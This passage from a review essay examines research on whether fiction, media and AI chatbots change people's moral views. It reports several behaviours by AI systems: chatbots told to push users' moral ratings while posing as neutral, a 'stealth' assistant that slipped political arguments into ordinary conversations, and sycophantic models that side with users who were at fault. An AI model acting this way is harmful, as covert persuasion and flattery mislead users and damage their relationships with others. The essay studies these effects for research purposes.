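The Rwandan trial involved only about a dozen communities, so a few unusual villages can have a large effect on its results. Listeners also heard the programme together, as Rwandans often did, and talked about it. They could see how their neighbours reacted, which gave them good evidence about local norms that a man alone with his phone would lack. An AI companion might still affect his idea of what is normal, but neither the trial nor Rahmani and colleagues' pooled results show that it would. Only eight of the pooled comparisons measured perceived norms, and their average effect was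 0.06, with an interval from well below zero to well above it.

The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera randomly assigned young adults in Nigeria to watch *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about relationships and HIV, or another series without those themes. About eight months later, the *MTV Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to have had an HIV test. They also knew more about the disease and disapproved more of risky behaviour. The researchers showed some viewers additional material about what other young people thought, but this made no clear difference. The series seems to have worked mainly by giving viewers information.

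The two trials are compatible. A Nigerian viewer who learned where to get a test and why it mattered could act on that information alone, whereas a Rwandan villager who wanted to challenge an official needed to know whether the neighbours would object. Paying back a friend is more like getting the test, because the man can do it without anyone's approval. But whether he feels ashamed of not paying probably depends on what he thinks others would say.

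### The suicides after *Werther*

The most famous claim about fiction causing harm is that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself, led young men across Europe to do the same. Voinea and colleagues describe these deaths as "narrative-driven contagion" and suggest that identifying with Werther played a significant role. They use the case to introduce their argument about chatbots and cite a 1974 study by the sociologist David Phillips, who named the "Werther effect".

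Phillips, however, studied newspapers, and found that suicides rose after prominent reports of real people's suicides. This gives newspapers a serious reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence about a novel. Contemporary reports linked *Werther* to particular deaths, some of people who had owned the book, and several authorities banned it. Nobody kept records that could show whether more young men died after 1774 than would have died anyway. People who were already desperate may also have been drawn to a famous book about despair.

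Better records don't always settle such questions. In the month after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 series about a teenager's suicide, the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was about 29% higher than researchers had predicted from earlier years. The increase was mainly among boys, although the story centres on a girl. The communication researcher Dan Romer reanalysed the figures to account for a rate that was already rising. He found no clear effect on girls and noted that the rise among boys had begun before the release.

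None of this shows that stories about suicide are harmless, and a small increase in a rare event would be very hard to detect. The uncertainty also doesn't excuse a company whose chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, because the encouragement is wrong whether or not he acts on it. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no influence. A list of these deaths can't show how many the chatbots caused without an estimate of how many would have happened anyway.

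### How to run a trial with AI characters

To learn what the companion teaches, a researcher should start with Paluck's choice of comparison and randomly assign people to companions that are equally warm, talkative and good at remembering, but differ in how they treat people who aren't present. One might side with the user in every quarrel, while a second asks how the other person sees it. Comparing people who have the companion only with people who have none would mix up the effect of its values with the effect of having something to talk to at night. Adding a group without a companion would show whether using one has effects of its own.

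Kidd and Castano were right to use several texts of each kind, since a single text might have worked for some accidental reason. A trial of AI characters should likewise include several characters with each attitude, with different names and manners. It should also include attitudes that the researchers expect to be harmful, which studies of fiction seldom do. The researchers would have to keep these attitudes mild and explain them to participants afterwards. They should publish their predictions in advance and report the results, whatever they are.

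The trial would need about 550 people in each group at the end to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, the average for social tasks in Dodell-Feder and Tamir's meta-analysis. If a quarter of the participants dropped out, it would have to start with more than 730 in each group. The researchers should also keep testing people who stop using their companion, because those who find it irritating may leave one group more often than another, which would undo the benefit of random assignment.

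Participants should use the companion for months and answer questions before they start, when they finish and several months later. The questions should cover what they think is right and, separately, what they think most people do and approve of. Paluck's Rwandan trial found changes in behaviour that questions about belief would have missed, so the researchers also need a test of behaviour like the one with the stereo. They could pay everyone slightly too much, politely ask for the difference back, and count how many people return it.

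## What a conversation about right and wrong with an AI does to moral judgement

Researchers have run several experiments to test whether an AI can change people's moral views. They give the AI a position, let people discuss a moral problem with it, and ask for their verdict afterwards. The conversations last minutes rather than months, and they always address the moral question explicitly, whereas a user complaining to an AI companion often doesn't. Some experiments found large shifts and others hardly any, partly because they compared the AI with different things.

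### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One reasoned from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences (deontology), and the other favoured whatever would do the most good overall (utilitarianism).

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the two chatbots. The participants discussed each dilemma with it, in two or three exchanges on average, and then judged the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

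One dilemma can't show which principle someone is using. A person who refuses to kill one man to save five may care a great deal about the rule against killing or very little about the five. Lyu and colleagues therefore compared responses to two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so rules and outcomes both count against it. An invented example of the first kind is breaking a man's arm to save five lives, and the matching example of the second is breaking it to save five suitcases.

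Suppose a participant rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 cases like the suitcases and in 6 of the 10 cases like the lives. The outcome score, U, is the difference between the two rates:

U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

The method treats U as the chance that outcomes decide the participant's answer, which leaves 0.7 for cases that they don't decide. The rule score, D, is how often the participant rejects the harm in those remaining cases:

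D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86

The table gives the average scores in standard deviations, with zero as the average for the whole experiment.

| Chatbot and score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based chatbot: rule score** | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| **Rule-based chatbot: outcome score** | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| **Outcome-based chatbot: rule score** | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
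| **Outcome-based chatbot: outcome score** | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle by more than 0.8 and made no clear difference to the score for the other. Two weeks later, the score for rules had fallen by 0.23 and the score for outcomes by 0.16, so people had kept roughly 70% of the shift towards rules and 80% of the shift towards outcomes. Lyu and colleagues describe the first shift as fading slightly and the second as stable, but such similar falls are weak evidence that one shift lasts longer than the other.

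Lyu and colleagues also conclude that people had internalised the arguments instead of just going along with the chatbot. But the participants answered the same questions each time, so someone who decided during the discussion that a particular sacrifice was justified might have remembered that decision two weeks later and repeated it. New dilemmas at the last stage would have shown whether people applied the principle to cases they had not discussed.

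Everyone in this experiment used a chatbot, so the changes from week to week also include any effect of seeing the same dilemmas again. Comparing the two chatbots avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to them. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, still large compared with anything in the research on fiction.

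### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without an AI. People who used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules than the control group and 0.75 lower on outcomes. The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores by 0.67 standard deviations and made no clear difference to rule scores. Answering the questions can't explain these differences, since the control group answered them too. But the control group hadn't read any arguments, so a well-written pamphlet might have had the same effect as the chatbots.

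The participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns and the torture of terrorists. They rated each policy, and their likelihood of voting for it, on seven-point scales. According to Lyu and colleagues, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less likely to vote for each policy, by about 0.2 to 0.5 of a point. The outcome-based chatbot had no clear effect of this kind on any policy.

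Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Someone anxious not to break a moral rule may prefer to leave the law as it is, while people who want the best outcome can still disagree about which policy would produce it. The result suggests an influence on questions outside the dilemmas. But it depends on multiplying the chatbot's effect on rule scores by the association between rule scores and opinions about policy, and random assignment supports only the first. Religious people may score highly on rules and also oppose abortion without either causing the other, and the calculation would still produce an effect.

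### Stricter and more lenient

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked people about more ordinary wrongs. They recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 at the University of Hong Kong and showed each one eight scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. The participants rated how immoral each act was on a scale from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them gave a third rating.

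For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. It was instructed to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. If the participant had rated the act above 5, it brought up mitigating factors such as pressure or good motives. If the rating was below 5, it asked about harms and duties, and if the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, a different chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

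When the chatbot argued for strictness, average ratings among the 26 people who had rated at least one of these acts below 5 rose immediately from 3.19 to 4.44, and were 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the scenarios without a moral discussion stayed at about 5.5.

Part of these shifts could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. People's moral ratings vary even without an AI. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), people rated the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and 49% of the ratings changed. The correlation between the two sets was 0.66. Someone who gives the promoted relative an 8 may be in an unforgiving mood, and will probably give a lower number next time. Teng and colleagues' chatbot always pushed ratings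 above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, the same directions in which regression would move them.

The average rating in the comparison scenarios could have stayed flat because high ratings, which would tend to fall, and low ones, which would tend to rise, cancelled out. Teng and colleagues checked this by splitting the comparison ratings at 5. Neither half changed much during the five-minute chat, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did, so the immediate effect seems to be real. But over the next two weeks, the high comparison ratings fell significantly and the low ones drifted up.

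Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, because the targeted ratings held steady while the others regressed. But that regression also narrowed the gap between the two sets of ratings. If the ratings in Hong Kong were as stable as those in the study without an AI, then by a rough calculation, regression alone would move each group about a third of the way towards the overall average of 6.06. After two weeks, the high ratings would have fallen from 7.48 to about 7.0, and the low ones would have risen from 3.19 to about 4.2. These changes are about two-thirds as large as those observed. The two studies differed in their people, scenarios and time intervals, so the true share could be larger or smaller. But the lasting effect of the conversations is probably well below the raw figures.

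There is also no good evidence that the effect grew with time, although Teng and colleagues suggest it did. The difference between the ratings straight after the conversation and those two weeks later was not statistically significant in either direction. The comparison group chatted about cats and dogs instead of a scenario, so the study also can't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about one for five minutes. A chatbot that discussed the promotion without taking a side would be a better comparison.

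### Whether people noticed

Teng and colleagues conclude that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's aim. Their evidence is that participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. But these judgements don't measure awareness, since a customer can like a car dealer and find him convincing while knowing that he is trying to sell a car. The researchers could have asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, and in which direction.

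An older experiment came closer to measuring awareness. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports a study from December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Participants considered the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Each read one answer from ChatGPT, which had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Their judgements moved towards the answer they had read, whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

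Krügel and colleagues then asked people whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would. But the judgements people thought they would have made without it also differed depending on which advice they had read, and leaned towards that advice. The analysis includes only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the result applies to people who paid attention. It suggests that people can know what an AI recommended and still underestimate its influence on them.

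### A debate in which the AI did most of the moving

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, seem to have found the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 public controversies, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS or whether schools should require community service. Some debated a GPT-4o chatbot that opposed their view for at least ten minutes. Others debated a version that also knew their age, job and general opinions. A control group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

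On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after they read a page of opposing arguments (the control group), 0.87 after the ordinary debate with the chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. But people in every group changed their ratings, and the experiment shows only that debating with the chatbot had no clear advantage over reading the page. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so some of the 0.75 must be the ordinary variation people show when they answer a question twice.

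The AI's position moved further than the user's. The researchers measured this by giving the model the transcript of each debate and asking it to rate its own position. It had moved by 1.19 points after ordinary debates and 1.48 after personalised ones, usually towards neutrality rather than all the way to the other side. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the person and the AI narrowed mainly because the AI moved, compared with 36 in which it narrowed mainly because the person did. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the AI started near one end of the scale and had little room to move except towards the user. Even so, the AI had been instructed to oppose the user, and it often softened its position within a quarter of an hour. This tendency to give way is related to sycophancy, and it limits how much an AI character can teach anyone, since a character that abandons its view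 has less chance to pass it on.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Lyu and colleagues found much larger changes in moral judgement than Jiang and colleagues did. Lyu and colleagues' participants saw 20 versions of the same lesson, whereas Jiang and colleagues' participants debated a single topic. Many people already have opinions about tracking children, but few have a settled view about which stranger to sacrifice. Lyu and colleagues also compared people who had heard arguments with people who had heard none, while everyone in the debate experiment encountered the opposing case in some form. The results are therefore compatible. Moral arguments can move people who have no firm view, and hearing those arguments from an AI in conversation may not move people much more than reading them on a page.

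### Advice with and without reasons

If people change their minds because of arguments, better arguments should change them more. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They distinguish deferring to an adviser, which means believing something because the adviser said it, from being persuaded by the adviser's reasons. A commuter whose friend tells him not to buy a mountain bike may simply trust the friend, or he may see for himself that the bike would be a waste of money once the friend mentions that the route to work is flat and paved.

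Their dilemmas were ordinary. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. The participants, all in the UK, marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider. In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written in favour of either the selfish or the generous option. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy made no clear difference, although people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. A dissertation by Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advice across four studies.

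In the second experiment, 490 people first asked "AdviceAI" about other problems. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest useless ones, such as telling somebody with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. The people who got useless answers thought much less of AdviceAI, but when it later gave them sensible advice about a dilemma, they followed it about as much as the others did.

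The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons the AI gave. The AI always recommended the selfish option, and supported it with good reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or nonsense, such as a warning that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Good reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement. Nonsense backfired, making answers about 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI's recommendation as long as it seems good enough, and look at the reasons mainly to check for obvious faults. In an experiment with 1,269 people, Krügel's group similarly found that advice with reasons was no more persuasive than advice without them, whether it came from a chatbot or a person (*Justification optional*, 2026).

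A different explanation is that the good reasons told people nothing new. Anyone can see that $300 is more than $200, and a restatement that mentions both prices may remind people of the reason without stating it. In a less familiar dilemma, an argument could add more. Explanations did matter in a Russian experiment with 165 people, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). A supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, gave unpopular answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem. People moved towards these answers considerably more when the voice added a sentence or two of philosophy, and nearly as much as when six actors on a video call all gave the unpopular answer. But the explanations mentioned things like "the principle of double effect", so they may have worked by making the AI sound like an expert, which would still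 be deference.

Landes and colleagues' results cast doubt on the claim that Lyu and colleagues' participants internalised the arguments, because the participants may just have accepted 20 recommendations. The results are also worrying in the case of the companion. "Your friend is being petty" gives no reasons, but on this evidence it might influence the man as much as a careful paragraph would. It might even influence him more than a bad argument, because he could notice that the argument was bad.

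### Changed answers and changed values

All these experiments measure answers, and people can change an answer without changing what they value. If the man learns that his friend has just inherited a house, he may decide that the rent money can wait. A new fact has changed his answer about one debt, but he may still care just as much about repaying people. His values change if he comes to give a lender's claim less weight in general, including in cases he has never discussed.

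Lyu and colleagues' scores are calculated from participants' answers, so a change in score may not reflect a change in anything deeper. The participant in the earlier example had an outcome score of 0.3. If the outcome-based chatbot persuaded that person to accept the harm in three more of the ten conflicting dilemmas, the score would double to 0.6. This could happen because the participant now cared more about outcomes, or because they had taken the chatbot's word on those three dilemmas.

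Teng and colleagues' questions about punishment are a modest test of whether a change extends beyond the answer the chatbot targeted. Someone who had really become more lenient about favouritism would probably want to punish the manager less. After two weeks, the chatbot's overall influence on punishment was no longer detectable. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was meant to change only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. That is reasonable, but it is hard to call the result a change in values, as their paper's title does, if it does not extend to such a closely related question. Lyu and colleagues' results on policies are better evidence of a general change, though people gave those opinions in the same session as the conversations.

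The evidence suggests that an AI that argues consistently for a moral position can change how people answer moral questions, sometimes by a lot, and that some of the change lasts at least two weeks. It is still unclear whether it changes their values. The studies by Lyu, Jiang, Landes and their colleagues all used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models, so a current AI character might be more persuasive.

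The participants didn't have to act on their answers either. Keeping the promise to the uncle costs $100 in the dilemma, but participants lost no money by favouring it. Landes and colleagues think AI moral advisers may have only slight effects on behaviour. A researcher could test this by giving people something to sell, letting them promise it to one buyer, and then presenting them with a better offer.

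The experiments also don't test moral influence that users didn't ask for. Participants knew they were considering a moral question, even if they didn't know which view the chatbot was promoting, but users often have something else in mind. The man might ask his companion to make a text message to his friend sound less defensive, and get back a friendly, well-written draft that doesn't mention the money.

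## What an AI character's manner does to users over weeks and months

A draft message that leaves out the money contains no moral claim that the man could accept or reject. If his companion influences him in such conversations, it is mainly through its manner: how readily it agrees, how warm it sounds, and whether it ever mentions the other person's side. Users encounter that manner in every exchange, including those about recipes. Researchers have studied agreement most, because sycophancy is common and they can switch it on and off in an experiment.

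### Agreement after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often AI models take the user's side. The researchers gave 11 leading models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the author in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the researchers had chosen only posts where the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong.

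They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones, on seven-point scales.

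| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone** | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human** | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Real conflict, live chat** | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people presumably already had firmer opinions. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. In the critical condition, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. The letters were not sent, so they are only statements of intent, but they are closer to conduct than ratings are.

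Participants preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". The man with the unpaid rent might also call his companion fair, since people seldom notice bias in their own favour.

A friendly, human-sounding tone made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply more when it was labelled as human, but it influenced them no more than when it was labelled as AI. In these experiments, people were influenced by whose side the reply took. A company could give the companion a dry, impersonal tone and it might still persuade the man that he had done nothing wrong.

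The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval but included no neutral reply, so the critical chatbot may have made people more contrite while the sycophantic one left them much as they were. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 1,099 people that used a neutral AI for comparison. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

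This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because blaming a friend is different from feeling that you are in the right. Cheng and colleagues also say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a companion that listened politely and never mentioned the loan might do the man nearly as much harm as one that called his friend petty.

The effect is also harder to call bad when the conflict is real. The forum's verdict gives some reason to think participants in the imagined dilemmas were at fault. Nobody judged the real conflicts independently, so some of the people who came away surer of themselves may have been right. But a chatbot that endorses nearly everyone can't distinguish them from people who were wrong.

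### Habits carried over to other people

A user who types "shorter" or "no, again" gets an instant, cheerful reply, and may eventually speak to a colleague in the same way. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this carryover of habits from AI to people "norm leakage". Older research found that people bring their social habits to computers, for instance by being polite to them. Norm leakage would run in the opposite direction. Gu and colleagues suspect that sycophancy makes it worse, because a partner that never objects rewards curtness and may make ordinary resistance from people seem unreasonable. They present this as a hypothesis, and say nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are in everyday life.

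The clearest support comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,261 people to spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photograph with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants were told it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption supposedly written by someone else, "Im bearly full!" Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower.

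People who thought they were talking to an AI had also been more demanding towards their partner than those who thought they were talking to Alex. But they were not clearly less polite, which is a problem for a theory in which politeness is one of the main habits at risk. No group worked alone, so we can't tell whether the AI made people harsher or a few minutes with "Alex" made them more generous. The low mark for that caption may also have been fair.

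Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested cooperation with 4,171 people. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both act selfishly. They played ten rounds against a simple program, which the researchers described as either a robot or a person, and then ten rounds with a real person. However the program had played, those who believed it was a robot cooperated less with the real person.

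In the first experiment, this could have been because people who had just met a robot suspected that the next player was one too. Harrell and Traeger changed the design of the second experiment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The effect on cooperation was smaller but remained. Having played with a robot multiplied the odds of cooperating by 0.74, which would lower a 60% chance of cooperating to about 53%.

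The program's behaviour also mattered, and this result is more relevant to an AI character's manner. Some programs always cooperated, some never did, some chose at random, and some played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. People who had faced tit for tat or constant cooperation were more cooperative towards the next person than those who had faced random choices, so good habits can carry over too. Those who had faced constant selfishness became less cooperative as the rounds went on. Participants also tended to exploit a robot that always cooperated, which gives some support to Gu and colleagues' view that an AI shouldn't be endlessly compliant.

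These experiments were short. Harrell and Traeger's sessions took about 10 and 13 minutes on average, including both partners, and in the second experiment the benefit of a cooperative first partner had disappeared by the fifth round with the second partner. Tey and colleagues asked for the rating immediately after the caption task and suggest that a "cool down" period might be enough to remove the effect. These results are far from showing that a user would become curt with friends after a year. Repetition could turn a passing mood into a habit, but people also learn to behave differently in different settings. For example, someone may swear at a printer but not at a receptionist.

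### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The longest experiment on whether a chatbot can gradually change its users' opinions concerned politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service with web search, voice and the other features of a commercial assistant. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the trial began so that they would get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

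- The stealth group's chatbot had instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The single-conversation group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

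Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the stealth group. The subject came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

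Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth shift was equivalent to 1 percentage point of support, and the shift from the open conversation to 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the stealth effect was growing.

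A side experiment on the same service suggests that the chatbot could persuade people when they did discuss the subject. In the third week, before the main trial, the researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media. It presented social media favourably to some people and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

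### A rare topic and a constant manner

Lack of exposure explains only part of the small effect. The stealth instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, its average effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is twice the overall effect but only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

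The arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they were usually asides. Timing matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the stealth group had heard their last argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099. If the open conversation's effect had faded as the social media effect did, it would have been about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the overall stealth effect.

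The trial is therefore good evidence that a company can't easily change political opinions by slipping an occasional argument into ordinary use. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a character's manner. The chatbot could make its argument only when a user mentioned work or money, whereas a sycophantic character can agree with a user on any subject, including an email, a diet and a sister-in-law in one evening.

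The contrast is sharper for companions than for general assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. An ordinary assistant may therefore judge its users' friends about as rarely as the stealth chatbot mentioned basic income, whereas the man talks to his companion about his friend most evenings. Any large influence the assistant has on how people treat their friends would have to come from its manner in other conversations, and nobody has shown that praising people for a spreadsheet makes them less fair to their friends.

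Constant exposure doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the stealth chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further. These numbers are too small to tell us much about hundreds of repetitions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that each repetition adds as much as the last.

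The stealth chatbot also argued against its users' views, while a sycophantic companion argues for them. The man is already annoyed with his friend, so the companion meets less resistance but also has less room to change his opinion. It might mainly keep him from calming down, which an experiment designed to reverse people's views would not detect. Velez and colleagues also asked people only about their own views, so they would have missed a change in perceived norms like the one after the Rwandan radio drama.

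People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, wanted to come back to the AI that flattered them. The market is therefore a much weaker check on a flattering manner than on covert propaganda, because a company that hides political arguments in its chatbot risks losing customers, while one whose chatbot flatters users may gain them.

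### Trials that last for weeks

The dilemma experiments by Lyu et al. and Teng et al. retested participants after two weeks, but those participants had discussed the problems with a chatbot only once. Only a few trials have had people talk repeatedly over time to an AI with a particular manner.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. They assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which a user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

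People who used the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. But the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, differed by only 0.01.

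Humility is the closest thing to a value that this trial measured, and the result is mildly reassuring. But with roughly 340 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect of 0.1. The sycophantic AI's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people reported acting on such advice. A sycophantic AI may therefore change how people treat their friends without lowering their scores on a humility questionnaire.

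In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. The other roughly 45% preferred an AI that didn't flatter them, which is encouraging for a company that wants to sell a better product.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied warmth instead of agreement. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first, people rated the warmer versions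 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Over the month, people with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. People became most attached to the moderately warm versions. A month of use did not clearly improve participants' psychological or social health.

Taken with Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests that warmth and agreement have different effects. Warmth had no clear effect on how people judged a quarrel, but it can make them attached to the character they discuss it with. Attachment may increase the character's influence indirectly, because people who keep returning hear its opinions more often. A cold companion that called the friend petty might persuade the man once, but he may be more likely to return to a warm one and hear it again. Nobody has tested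 warmth and agreement together for long enough to know whether this happens.

Other trials of similar length have measured attachment, loneliness and preferences. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and recorded loneliness, time spent with others, emotional dependence and problematic use. A month-long experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), run with OpenAI, tested whether talking to an AI daily led people to prefer it to other people. Akbulut and colleagues gave 992 people relationship advice for five days from an AI that either had or lacked information about them. Repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the AI more than personalised advice did.

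### Taking the AI away

Zhao and colleagues reversed the usual design by taking AI away. They blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants, randomly assigning them to go without for either 14 days or one. During the trial, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

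Participants knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have reported the benefits they expected. They had also used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and the effect was not clearly related to how long they used it each day. But the result supports the earlier worry that even a companion with no bad attitudes could displace a man's friends. He would then lose the people most likely to tell him to pay back the rent money.

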